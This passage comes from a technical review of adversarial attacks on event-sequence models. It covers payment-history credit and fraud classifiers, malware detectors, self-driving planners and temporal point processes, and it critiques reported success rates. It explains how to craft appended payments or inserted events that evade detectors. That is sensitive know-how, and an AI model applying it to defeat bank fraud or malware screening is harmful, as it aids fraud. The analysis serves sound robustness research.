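| Data | HotFlip | SamplingFool | DILMA, β = 0 | DILMA | Sampled DILMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
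| Question types | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Insurance fraud | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Payments, age group | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Payments, gender | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

HotFlip has the highest score on six of the seven datasets, and SamplingFool has the highest on the other. Even the embedding version of the fast gradient sign method beats sampled DILMA on six. DILMA's main advantage is that it does better than HotFlip after the target model has trained on attacked examples.

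Fursov and colleagues attribute SamplingFool's win on the age data to the low quality of the target model, which is wrong for more than half of the clients. If many of the model's predictions are borderline, almost any plausible replacement might change them. On the insurance data, where the model nearly always predicts "no fraud", SamplingFool scored 0.01.

Sampling helped DILMA much more than the learned distance did. Setting β to 0 removes the distance from the loss. Restoring the distance raised the score on five datasets by at most 0.07 and lowered it on the other two by 0.02 and 0.08, leaving the average over all seven unchanged at 0.41. Drawing candidates at random instead of taking the most probable events raised the average to 0.55. The gradient also helped, since sampled DILMA beat SamplingFool on every dataset except age.

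The distance term also didn't limit DILMA to a single edit. On the text datasets, ordinary DILMA averaged 1.5 to 2.6 edits, while HotFlip averaged 1.0 to 1.3. The extra edits lower DILMA's score considerably. On film reviews from MR, DILMA lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.28 and HotFlip by 0.27, but DILMA used 2.6 edits and HotFlip used 1.0.

The ranking changed in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, which used the large language model RoBERTa as the target and an LSTM as the substitute. DILMA with the learned distance beat HotFlip on all four text datasets, scoring 0.02 to 0.24 against HotFlip's 0.02 to 0.09. A greedy synonym search did better than DILMA on one set of film reviews. The learned distance again made little difference, raising DILMA's score by no more than 0.02 on three datasets and slightly lowering it on the fourth.

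### When the search exploits a surrogate's mistakes

The average error of a learned surrogate understates its danger, because an optimiser searches for sequences with a low loss, and some have a low loss only because a surrogate's estimate for them is wrong. For example, if the distance network estimates one edit for a trace that really has four, the distance term is 0 instead of 9β, and the gradient leads DILMA towards that trace.

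The same problem arises when researchers use models trained on past data to search for better designs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that optimising a learned model can lead the search into regions the training data barely covers, where the model can overestimate how good a design is. DILMA's distance network trains on randomly corrupted sequences and unrelated pairs, but the adjusted language model may produce different kinds of changes.

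One remedy in the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) is to search for inputs that fool the surrogate and penalise its predictions there. An attacker has an easier option for edit distance, because the true value takes very little computation. They could run the attack, count the real edits in the resulting sequences, and add the sequences and their edit counts to the network's training data.

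DILMA's final selection uses the true edit count, so errors in the learned distance mostly waste search steps. Errors in the substitute classifier are more serious, because DILMA uses the same substitute to guide the search and to choose the final sequence. A sequence that exploits an error specific to the substitute passes both stages but fails against the bank's model. The attacker can't check for this in advance without access to the bank's predictions.

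### Copying part of a self-driving system

A surrogate is also useful when the full model is available but differentiating through everything around it would take too much computation. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) looked for manoeuvres by another car that would make a self-driving system crash. The system plans its route from six cameras' video, so each manoeuvre would need new video. Rendering one 5.4-second clip takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and one attack would need around sixty clips.

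They copied the system's route planner and froze its weights. They replaced the part that processes video with a small network, called an adapter, trained to convert the positions of cars and lanes into the features that the planner expects. The training loss compares both these features and the resulting route with those of the real system. This shortcut relies on the real system detecting other cars reliably. In about 96% of the crashes that Seyam and colleagues analysed, the system had detected the other car before hitting it.

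Finding 50 attacks with the surrogate took about 30 processor hours per system, compared with an estimated 4,300 for a search that rendered every candidate. The table shows how well the surrogate matched the two systems tested.

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collisions that were real, in ordinary driving | 60% | 67% |
| Real collisions that the surrogate predicted, in ordinary driving | 57% | 54% |
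| Attacks that made the real system crash | 32 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

The surrogate missed almost half of the real collisions, but this mattered little because Seyam and colleagues needed to find only some of the system's weaknesses. They trained each system on the 50 scenes made for it, with each scene paired with a safe escape route. In a separate simulator, this training cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. The attacks were partly specific to each system, as DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only to 30.8% when it trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive.

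If a slow or non-differentiable step prepares a bank's data, the bank could test its own model in the same way, by freezing the model and training an adapter to replace that step. An outside attacker couldn't do this, because the method requires the model's weights.

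## Attacks that only insert events

Most of the attacks described so far replace events, but bank clients can usually only add new payments to their histories. *FraudBench* likewise assumes that, for financial data in general, an attacker can influence a new transaction or a self-reported detail, but not credit-bureau records or the account's history. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) attacks models that detect fake reviewers and vandals only by adding a new post, since website users often can't edit old ones.

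If the original sequence is x₁ to xₙ and the attacker appends k events, the model reads

x′ = (x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₖ)

An attack that only inserts k events makes the sequence k events longer, so the edit distance from the original is exactly k, and the attacker doesn't need a network to estimate it.

Appending also leaves far fewer options to search. With 400 event types, appending two events to a 50-event history can produce 400² = 160,000 different sequences, compared with about 211 million if the two events can be inserted anywhere. At 10,000 model runs a second, testing all 160,000 takes 16 seconds. Testing every choice of three appended events takes less than two hours, and four takes about a month. An attacker who wants to add one or two payments and has a substitute model can therefore find the merchant categories that best mislead the substitute by trying them all, without using gradients.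 Faster search methods become useful only when the attacker adds more events or also has to search over amounts.

### Four groups of bank clients

The main evidence on appended payments comes from the 2021 study by Fursov and colleagues, which used four datasets.

| Data | Prediction | Clients | Average history | Merchant codes | Accuracy of the GRU target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | One of four age groups | 29,973 | 86 payments | 187 | 56% |
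| Age 2 | One of four age groups | 6,886 | 42.5 payments | 409 | 66% |
| Client leaving | Leaves or stays | 5,000 | 48.4 payments | 344 | 67% |
| Scoring | Defaults or repays | 332,216 | 268 payments | 400 | 86% |

The published figures for Scoring can't all be right. With an average of 268 payments each, 332,216 clients would have made 89 million payments, but the paper lists 3.1 million.

The target trains on 65% of each dataset and the substitute on the other 35%, and the attacker never queries the target while preparing the attack. The two models are still about equally accurate. On Scoring, for example, the GRU substitute is right for 83% of clients and the target for 86%. Fursov and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 histories, so chance could move a result by about three percentage points either way.

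### Choosing the new payments

Concat FGSM, the gradient-based attack, adds placeholder or random payments to the end of the history and changes only those, using the embedding version of the fast gradient sign method for up to 30 steps. One version finishes adjusting each payment before adding the next. Another adds all the payments at once and adjusts them together, so it may find payments that only work in combination. The published results have a single row for Concat FGSM on each dataset, so they don't show which version works better.

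Concat Sampling Fool applies SamplingFool to the end of the history. It draws a hundred or more possible endings from a masked language model trained on payment histories and keeps the one that most degrades the substitute model's prediction. A sequential version adds one payment at a time, each time choosing the payment that most lowers the substitute's probability for the correct class.

### How many predictions change

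The table shows the share of predictions that each attack changed, which is one minus the paper's adversarial accuracy. Both models are GRUs. "Full access" means the attacker used the target itself instead of a substitute.

| Data | Payments added | How the attack chose them | Through a substitute | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 2 | Sampled together | 51% | 77% |
| Age 1 | 2 | Sampled one at a time | 55% | – |
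| Age 1 | 4 | Gradient | 53% | 100% |
| Age 2 | 2 | Sampled together | 75% | 85% |
| Age 2 | 2 | Sampled one at a time | 88% | – |
| Age 2 | 4 | Gradient | 81% | 95% |
| Client leaving | 2 | Sampled together | 38% | 47% |
| Client leaving | 2 | Sampled one at a time | 45% | – |
| Client leaving | 4 | Gradient | 54% | 65% |
| Scoring | 6 | Sampled together | 27% | 20% |
| Scoring | 6 | Gradient | 56% | 86% |

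On Scoring, the paper lists an accuracy of 0.86 before the attack and an adversarial accuracy of 0.44 after six payments chosen by gradient were added. Adversarial accuracy here is the share of predictions that stayed the same, not the share that were correct. Because there are only two possible outcomes, changing a wrong prediction makes it right. The accuracy after the attack could therefore be between 0.30, if the attack changed only correct predictions, and 0.58, if it also corrected every wrong one.

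That is still a lot of damage from payments that make up about 2% of an average history. But a client applying for credit wants the model to change its prediction from default to repayment, and the results don't separate these changes from those in the opposite direction, so we can't tell how much of the damage would help a borrower.

On Scoring, Sampling surprisingly changed fewer predictions with full access to the target than through a substitute, even though it lowered the target's confidence more (by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.05). Many of the predictions it weakened were probably too confident to flip.

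Attacks that could only add payments to the end of the history were still surprisingly effective. On Scoring, the gradient attack that replaces existing payments changed 33% of predictions with an average of 8.4 edits, while appending six payments changed 56%. On Client leaving, appending four payments worked as well as replacing an average of 8.7. Fursov and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks give more weight to the most recent events. That would explain the result, although their GRU processes each history in both directions.

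Longer histories were harder to attack. On Client leaving, the attacks changed fewer predictions for clients with many payments, and successful attacks on those clients had to add more events.

### The claim of 80% success

Fursov and colleagues write that changing no more than two payments on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* repeats the claim, saying that black-box attacks that modify one or two payments succeed with a probability above 0.8.

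The paper's own results mostly contradict this claim. When the target and the substitute are both GRUs, eight of the attacks made through the substitute average two edits or fewer, including two that replace payments. Seven of the eight changed between 38% and 75% of predictions. Only the attack on Age 2 that samples two payments one at a time exceeded 80%, changing 88% of predictions.

Even that figure may be wrong. When every attack makes exactly two edits, the normalised accuracy drop must equal half the share of changed predictions, which would be 0.44. The paper reports 0.39, which corresponds to 78%. The two measures agree in the other five GRU results with two appended payments. A changed prediction also doesn't always mean that the attack fooled the model, because the target model was already wrong for a third of the clients in Age 2.

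Six more attacks with two edits or fewer used a substitute of a different type from the target. Only one changed more than 80% of the target's predictions. On Age 1, it inserted two sampled payments chosen through a GRU and changed 91% of a convolutional network's predictions. The other five attacks changed between 18% and 60%.

When the attacker had full access to a GRU, adding two sampled payments changed 85% of predictions on Age 2, so the claim holds for that dataset. The same attack changed fewer than 80% of predictions on Age 1 and Client leaving.

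### What any addition would do

The payments study gives no success rates for adding random payments, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage comes from choosing them well. A study by He and colleagues does compare a trained attack with a simpler one. They use Gumbel-softmax to train a text generator to write a post that misleads the classifier while matching the user's style and interests. The simpler attack, Copycat, reposts one of the user's old posts on a similar topic. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct prediction when the attacker had full access. TIES is part of a model that Facebook used to detect malicious accounts, and HRNN is a recurrent network.

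| Classifier and data | Reposting an old post | PETGEN |
|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia editors | 21% | 27% |
| TIES, Wikipedia editors | 16% | 24% |
| HRNN, Yelp reviewers | 8% | 21% |
| TIES, Yelp reviewers | 12% | 36% |

On Wikipedia, reposting achieved most of the trained generator's effect, but choosing the text carefully mattered much more on Yelp. Adding one post is also a large change for these users, because the median user had 15 posts on Wikipedia and 9 on Yelp.

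Carelessly chosen additions had much less effect in a public competition on credit default. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) describe the competition in *Designing an attack-defense game*. Participants received payment histories of at least 300 events and could change up to ten payments per client. The organisers' baseline attack found the client whom the model placed most confidently in each class, then added that client's last ten payments to the histories of clients in the opposite class. The model's ROC AUC stayed at about 0.69, close to its value without an attack. Ten random changes per client also barely affected it.

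This makes it less likely that adding any six payments would produce the results on Scoring. The evidence is weaker for the age data, where the models make many more mistakes and more of their predictions may be borderline.

### When the substitute is a different kind of model

An outside attacker is unlikely to know which type of network the bank uses, so Fursov and colleagues repeated their attacks with different network types for the target and the substitute. The table shows the share of predictions changed by adding payments chosen by gradient, six on Scoring and four on the other datasets.

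| Data | GRU attacked through a GRU | LSTM attacked through a CNN | CNN attacked through a GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 53% | 70% | 98% |
| Age 2 | 81% | 20% | not reported |
| Client leaving | 54% | 57% | 47% |
| Scoring | 56% | 36% | 50% |

Using a convolutional network (CNN) as the surrogate for an LSTM weakened the attack on Age 2. Adversarial accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.80, and the added payments made the LSTM more confident on average. On Age 1, the same mismatch made the attack stronger. The effect also varied by dataset when the payments were sampled. The share of changed predictions fell from 75% to 18% on Age 2 but rose by 8 to 12 percentage points on the other three datasets.

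Fursov and colleagues describe the attacks as markedly weaker when the architectures differ, a description that fits the results on Age 2 much better than those on Age 1. Their comparison also changes both the target and the substitute. Perhaps a CNN trained on Age 1 is easier to mislead than a GRU. Attacking an LSTM through another LSTM would help separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include that test.

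The competition gives clearer evidence. With full access to a GRU, the best participants lowered its ROC AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25. A value below 0.5 is worse than random guessing, because the model tends to rank clients who repay as riskier than clients who default. Attacks on hidden models built by other participants lowered the ROC AUC by only about 0.05 on average.

Zaytsev and colleagues then tested how well attacks carry over between a GRU and gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. The input to their boosting model is a set of summaries of each history, such as total spending in a merchant category. The table gives the ROC AUC of each model.

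| Changes to the histories | GRU | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Ten at random | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Up to ten, chosen using the GRU | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Up to ten, chosen using gradient boosting | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Each attack ruins the predictions of the model it was built on but harms the other model little more than random changes do. A much smaller difference between models can also keep an attack from transferring. When Zaytsev and colleagues had the GRU average its predictions over nine random samples of each history, the attack built on the ordinary GRU lowered the ROC AUC only from 0.71 to 0.70.

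These attacks replace payments as well as adding them, so an attacker who could only append payments would presumably find it harder to succeed. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence. An attacker can counter this by using several models at once, as the competition's winning attack did. A version based on a mix of boosting models lowered the ROC AUC of the boosting model in the table to 0.60, but the GRU's only to 0.69.

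### How much the payments have to cost

Extra payments cost money, so an attack that needs large ones would be less of a threat. To test whether large payments are necessary, Fursov and colleagues used gradients to choose a single payment to add to each history in Age 1, and varied the limit on its amount.

| Limit on the amount | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| 300 | 91% |
| 500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
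| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The paper reports no real difference between the limits and explains that the model relies mostly on the merchant category. The higher limits look slightly better for the attacker. But a limit of 1,000 allows every payment that a limit of 300 does, so a perfect search could never do worse with it. The drop from 91% to 80% must therefore come from the search, and differences of that size are weak evidence about the effect of money.

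The success rates are also much higher than in the main results, where four payments chosen through a substitute changed only 53% of predictions on the same data. They look more like the results with full access. The paper doesn't state which kind of access the attacker had, so the amount could matter more when an attacker has to use a substitute.

### An event that means "insert nothing"

An attacker who can insert events anywhere has to decide at every position whether to add one. *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms* (Hu and Tan, 2017) makes this decision differentiable with a null event, which stands for adding nothing.

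The target models read the sequence of system calls a running program makes and label the program as harmless or malicious. In the formal version of the problem, the attacker can insert events but not remove any. A recurrent network, the generator, reads the sequence and fills one slot after each event with either a real event type or a null event, which means nothing is inserted.

Suppose the original sequence is A, B and the generator picks null after A and C after B. It then produces two versions of the result:

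- The real sequence, A, B, C, which leaves out the null event. The target model reads this one.
- The relaxed sequence, A, g₁, B, g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are Gumbel-softmax weightings of all the event types, including null. The substitute model reads this one.

The relaxed sequence has to keep the slot after A even though the real sequence has no event there. In that slot, null might have a weight of 0.7 and C a weight of 0.2. If the attacker deleted the slot, the loss would no longer depend on these weights, so the attacker couldn't learn from the gradient that inserting C after A would have worked better.

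The generator learns by minimising

L = log p − γ · (average probability of null)

where p is the substitute's probability that the sequence is malicious and γ sets the reward for leaving slots empty. The table shows how γ affects the result, using invented probabilities.

| Slots left empty | p | Loss with γ = 1 | Loss with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | −1.22 | −2.22 |
| Half | 0.10 | −2.80 | −3.30 |
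| None | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

With γ = 1, the loss is lowest when the generator fills every slot, although filling half of them already lowers p to 0.10. With γ = 2, the loss is lowest when it fills only half. Hu and Tan searched over much smaller values, such as 0.01 and 0.001. At 0.01, filling every slot adds only 0.01 to the loss, which a fall in p from 0.80 to 0.79 is enough to offset. The reward for null events may therefore have done little to keep the sequences short. Hu and Tan don't report how many events they inserted, so readers can't compare their attack with others at the same number of edits.

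The substitute trains alongside the generator. For each generated sequence, the target labels the real version, and the substitute learns to give the relaxed version the same label. The substitute thereby learns to treat slots with a high weight on null as empty, and to handle blends of events that the target would never receive. This training requires the target's decision on every sequence used. Attackers in the payments study needed labelled client histories but no such access to the target, so "black-box" means quite different things in the two studies.

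Hu and Tan tested the attack on six types of recurrent network. On the test data, the networks detected 91% to 94% of the original malicious sequences, but only 0.5% to 12% of the altered ones. The plain LSTM, which the substitute imitated least well, detected the largest share of altered sequences.

These rates are more precise than the data can support. The test set is 20% of a dataset of 180 programs, about 70% of them malicious, so it contains roughly 25 malicious programs. Detecting or missing one of them should change the rate by four percentage points, so a rate of 0.5% must count something else, perhaps segments of the recorded sequences or repeated attempts on the same program. Even if a network had detected none of the 25 programs, its true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The experiment shows that the attack worked on this sample, but not whether a detector would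 catch 1% or 10% of altered programs.

Insertion also has a built-in weakness, because it leaves every original event in the sequence. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) describes a detector that uses this by filtering out the inserted fragments and basing its decision on the units of behaviour it has learned to treat as critical.

A null event could also help an attacker who can only append. The gradient attack on Scoring always adds six payments, even if two would be enough. If each of the six slots could hold a null event, the attack could leave some empty, and a penalty on the expected cost of the others would favour cheap payments.

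Lee and Myung (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, use null events to find where inserted events would do the most damage to models that read event-camera recordings. They place null events, each with a time of 0, at pixels where nothing happened. The model also represents a pixel without events as 0, so the null events don't affect its prediction. The gradient with respect to a null event's time shows whether turning it into a real event would increase the loss. The attack inserts events where the gradients are largest, gives each one a random time, and improves the times with further gradient steps.

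The gradient describes what happens close to time 0, but the inserted event can land anywhere in the recording, so the ranking of places can be wrong for the same reason as HotFlip's ranking of replacements. The complete attack, which also shifts the times of existing events, succeeded on 98% of recordings in the N-Caltech101 dataset.

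## Reordering events and shifting their times

An attacker can keep every event in a sequence and change only their times. Moving an event far enough also changes the order. The main attack of this kind on events with types is PermTPP (Chakraborty et al., 2025). It targets marked temporal point processes, which model both the time and the type of each event as random.

### Events as a random process

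A marked temporal point process is a probability distribution over sequences of timed events. Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Temporal Point Processes*, note that the number of events is also random, and that marks are usually categories but can be real numbers. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (2026) treats each trace in a business process event log as one draw from a marked temporal point process. After Tom's Document Verification, such a model gives a probability distribution over the time of the next step instead of a single predicted time.

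These models use the conditional intensity λ(t | H), the rate at which events arrive at time t given the history H of earlier events. At a rate of 0.05 per minute, the chance of an event in the next six seconds is about 0.005. Each mark has its own intensity, and these intensities add up to λ. A mark's share of λ is the probability that an event at that moment has that mark.

In a Hawkes process, the classic example of a temporal point process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Temporal Point Process* (Khorshidi, Wang and Mohler, 2022) simulates one with a background rate of 0.2, in which each event adds 0.8 to the rate, an increase that then fades. Immediately after a single event the rate is 1.0, and one unit of time later it is 0.49.

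Past events can never lower the rate of a Hawkes process. Zuo, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Hawkes Process*, removed this restriction by computing the rate with a Transformer, and Chakraborty and colleagues attack their model. It adds each event's mark embedding to a set of sines and cosines of the event's time. Attention layers then produce a summary h(tⱼ) of the history up to event j, and the intensity for mark k is

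λₖ(t) = fₖ( αₖ · (t − tⱼ)/tⱼ + wₖ · h(tⱼ) + bₖ )

where fₖ is a smooth function that keeps the result positive and αₖ, wₖ and bₖ are learned. Both the sines and the division by tⱼ use absolute times. Five minutes after an event at minute 10, the fraction is 0.5, but five minutes after an event at minute 100 it is 0.05. Delaying a whole sequence can therefore change the model's predictions, although the evaluation distance of Chakraborty and colleagues counts such a delay as no change.

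Training maximises the log-likelihood of real sequences. If m is the probability of the mark that occurred, this is

log p = Σₙ [ log λ(tₙ | H) + log m(cₙ | H) ] − ∫ λ(t | H) dt

which matches the form in *Structured Neural Marked Point Processes for Interpretable Event Interaction Modeling* (2026). The sum rewards a high rate at the moments when events happened and a high probability for the right marks. The integral penalises a high rate while nothing was happening.

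Tom's Credit Check came 21 minutes after his Document Verification. Suppose the model predicts events at a constant rate of 0.05 per minute and assigns Credit Check a probability of 0.8. The event then contributes log 0.05 + log 0.8 − 0.05 × 21 = −4.27 to the log-likelihood. If an attack on the earlier events lowers the rate to 0.02 and the probability to 0.2, the contribution falls to −5.94.

Zuo and colleagues predict the time of the next event by averaging t over the density λ(t) · exp(−∫λ), where the exponential is the probability that nothing has happened yet. At a constant rate of 0.05 per minute, the prediction is 20 minutes after the last event. Chakraborty and colleagues print this formula without the exponential, which would make the predicted time infinite, so this is presumably a misprint.

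### When one event overtakes another

Suppose the attacker delays Tom's Initial Review until it comes after his Document Verification. Just before the swap, Document Verification is the last step before the Credit Check, and the model gives Credit Check a probability of 0.8. Just after the swap, Initial Review is the last step, and the probability drops to 0.1. The mark's part of the loss, −log m, jumps from 0.22 to 2.30, a change that the gradient before the swap does not reflect.

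The size of the jump depends on the model. The model by Zuo and colleagues has no separate code for an event's position. It represents order through the event times and a mask that stops each event from attending to later ones. With a single attention layer, the summary at the last event is a weighted sum over all the events, so swapping two earlier events that are almost simultaneous hardly changes it, but swapping the last two changes it abruptly. With more layers, earlier swaps can also cause a jump, because each swapped event attends to a different set of events than before.

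This problem doesn't arise when events have no marks, because the sorted list of times changes smoothly when one event overtakes another. This may be why Khorshidi and colleagues, whose point processes have no marks, could adapt attacks from images fairly directly. Chakraborty and colleagues describe PermTPP as the first attack on marked temporal point processes, which the 2022 paper by Khorshidi and colleagues doesn't contradict because its processes are unmarked.

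Most of the attacks by Khorshidi and colleagues take one or more gradient steps on the whole sequence, but two change a single event. "Time manipulation" removes the first event and inserts another at a random time, as someone might by reporting a fake crime to a police department that forecasts crime. The "gradient descent" attack does the same, then adjusts the new event's time by following the gradient. When the attacker had the target's parameters, the repeated fast gradient sign method did the most damage overall, but single-step attacks transferred better to other models.

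Khorshidi and colleagues found that the altered sequences looked close to the originals when they compared event times, but very different when they fitted an ordinary Hawkes process to them. Under the gradient attacks, the estimated background rate rose from 0.013 to about 1.0.

### A soft version of an order

When events have marks, the attacker has to search over orders. Tom's four events have 24 possible orders, which an attacker can test quickly. A sequence of 51 events, the average in Chakraborty and colleagues' Taobao data, has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁶. A greedy search could still test each of the 1,275 ways to swap two events and keep the best one, but it could miss swaps that are effective only in combination.

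A permutation matrix represents the order of events as numbers. It has a single 1 in every row and column, and zeros elsewhere. A 1 in row 2, column 3 moves the third event to second place. Multiplying the matrix by the list of times puts the times in the new order. A soft permutation matrix has fractions in place of the ones and zeros, so a position can receive 82% of one event and 18% of another.

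Softmax alone can't produce such a matrix. Applied to each row separately, it could place the same event in two positions and leave another event out. Sinkhorn normalisation corrects this by repeatedly adjusting the rows and columns. It starts from a seed matrix S, where Sᵢⱼ is a score for putting event j in position i:

1. Divide every score by the temperature τ and take the exponential.
2. Divide each row by its sum.
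3. Divide each column by its sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrix settles.

Take two events with scores S₁₁ = 2, S₁₂ = 1, S₂₁ = 0 and S₂₂ = 2, at a temperature of 1.

| Stage | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | 7.39, 2.72 | 1.00, 7.39 |
| Rows divided | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Columns divided | 0.86, 0.23 | 0.14, 0.77 |
| After a second round | 0.84, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.80 |
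| In the limit | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.18, 0.82 |

For two events, there is an exact formula for the limit. Dividing a row or a column by a number doesn't change the ratio A₁₁A₂₂/(A₁₂A₂₁), where A is the current matrix. At the start the ratio is exp((S₁₁ + S₂₂ − S₁₂ − S₂₁)/τ). In the limit both diagonal entries equal some p and the other two equal 1 − p, so the ratio is p²/(1 − p)². Taking the square root of both sides and solving for p gives

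p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁₁ + S₂₂ − S₁₂ − S₂₁)/(2τ)))

This is the logistic function of d/(2T), where d is the original order's score minus the swapped order's score and T is the temperature. Here d = 2 + 2 − 1 − 0 = 3.

| Temperature | Weight on the original order | Rise in that weight per unit of S₁₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000015 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the matrix is almost a real permutation, but the gradient is too small to learn from. In *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks*, Mena, Belanger and colleagues (2018) describe the same trade-off for larger matrices and warn that the blends can be nonsensical at high temperatures. They also prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the matrix converges to the real permutation with the highest total score. Standard algorithms can find that permutation exactly,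 but they provide no useful gradient.

In practice the software stops after a fixed number of rounds. If it ends by dividing the columns, the rows don't quite sum to one. After the first round in the example, the first row sums to 1.09, so a blend of two events at minute 100 would be placed at minute 109.

Mena and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the scores to draw random permutations, and call the result Gumbel-Sinkhorn. An exact draw would need separate noise for every possible order. They instead add noise to each entry of the matrix, which takes 2,601 random numbers for 51 events, so the draws only approximate the intended distribution. In the two-event example, the original order should be drawn 95% of the time but is drawn 89% of the time.

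They also used the method to train a network to sort numbers between 0 and 1, and it made a mistake in only 1% of lists of 120 numbers. On lists of 80 numbers between 1,000 and 1,001, it made at least one mistake every time. A network that reorders events might fail similarly on times outside the range it was trained on.

### How PermTPP builds an attack

Chakraborty and colleagues choose the order of the events first, then their times. In the table, Tom's times are in minutes after 23:00, and the attack swaps his second and third events.

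| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Enter Loan Application, 0 | Initial Review, 25 | Document Verification, 35 | Credit Check, 56 |
| New order | Enter Loan Application, 0 | Document Verification, 35 | Initial Review, 25 | Credit Check, 56 |
| New times | Enter Loan Application, 0 | Document Verification, 27 | Initial Review, 30 | Credit Check, 56 |

The middle row isn't a possible trace, because its times are out of order. The attack repairs this by moving Document Verification eight minutes earlier and Initial Review five minutes later. Because the attack chooses the order in advance, it doesn't have to find a swap by shifting one event's time past another's.

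Two neural networks make these choices. They work from the attacker's own point-process model, which is the target itself in the white-box setting.

1. The attacker's model reads the sequence and gives a summary hᵢ of the first i events, for every i.
2. A small network g compares the summaries in pairs and fills in the seed matrix, Sᵢⱼ = g(hᵢ, hⱼ).
3. Sinkhorn normalisation turns S into a soft permutation matrix P.
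4. The attack multiplies P by the list of times and by the list of marks to get a softly reordered sequence.
5. An attention network reads the reordered sequence and gives each event a time shift εᵢ. Its mask lets the shift for an event depend on that event and the ones before it in the new order.

The same network g scores every pair, so its number of parameters doesn't depend on the sequence length, but a sequence of 500 events requires 250,000 scores, compared with 2,500 for a sequence of 50. Chakraborty and colleagues call the second and third steps a Gumbel-Sinkhorn network, but their equations contain no Gumbel noise, so as written, the same sequence always gets the same matrix.

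To keep the times in the chosen order, the attack adds a hinge penalty, which is zero while a condition holds and grows steadily once it fails. If uᵢ is the time in position i before the shift, the penalty is

R = Σᵢ max(0, (uᵢ + εᵢ) − (uᵢ₊₁ + εᵢ₊₁))

plus a similar term that keeps the first time positive. For Tom's new order without any shifts, Document Verification comes ten minutes too late and R = 10. With shifts of −3 and +4 the two times are 32 and 29, so R = 3. With shifts of −8 and +5, R = 0. A penalty only discourages violations, so the final times may still break the chosen order.

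The two networks train together to minimise

Σ [ L + ρ_D · Dist + ρ_R · R ]

over all the sequences in the dataset, where ρ_D and ρ_R set the weight of the distance and the penalty. L is the log-likelihood of the original events given the altered history:

L = Σᵢ [ log λ(tᵢ | H′) − ∫ λ(τ | H′) dτ + log m(cᵢ | H′) ]

The integral runs from the altered time of the previous event to the original time of event i, so the attacker can lower L slightly without misleading the model. Moving the previous event ten minutes earlier lengthens the wait by the same amount, and at a rate of 0.05 per minute, that lowers L by 0.5 even if the predicted rate stays the same.

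Once trained, the networks can alter a new sequence in a single pass. The paper gives no timings to support the abstract's claim of lower inference times.

### What the distance lets through

The distance used by Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't keep the total deviation in event positions small, although they say they do this. It compares the two sequences position by position. If two events swap times exactly, the list of times stays the same, so the distance is only 2ρ, for the two mismatched marks.

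Swapping the times of Tom's Initial Review and his Credit Check moves each of them by 31 minutes and past another event. The distance is 2ρ, the same as for swapping the times of two neighbouring events. The attack in the table moves its two events by only 13 minutes in total, but its distance is 7 + 2ρ. An attacker can therefore keep the distance small by swapping the times of events, however far apart they are.

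In training, the attack minimises a version of the distance whose penalty for marks is ρ · (1 − m) per event, where m is the model's probability for the correct mark given the altered history. This penalty grows as m falls, but the attack is meant to lower m. Taken literally, the objective therefore both rewards and penalises misleading the model.

The reward usually outweighs the penalty. With a combined weight of k on the penalty, an event adds log m + k(1 − m) to the objective. If k is 1 or less, lowering m always lowers this sum. If k is 2, lowering m from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the sum slightly, so following the gradient makes the model more confident about events it already predicts with a probability above 0.5. The weights therefore affect both which events the attack damages and how far it may move them.

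### Half of one event and half of another

In the fourth step, Chakraborty and colleagues multiply P by the list of marks c₁ to cₙ, and then multiply each result by a weight vector, as if marks were plain numbers. If Initial Review is number 2 and Document Verification is number 3, an 82–18 blend gives 2.18. An equal blend of marks 1 and 3 gives 2, the mark for Initial Review, which was not part of the blend. The same attack would produce different values if the activities were numbered in another order.

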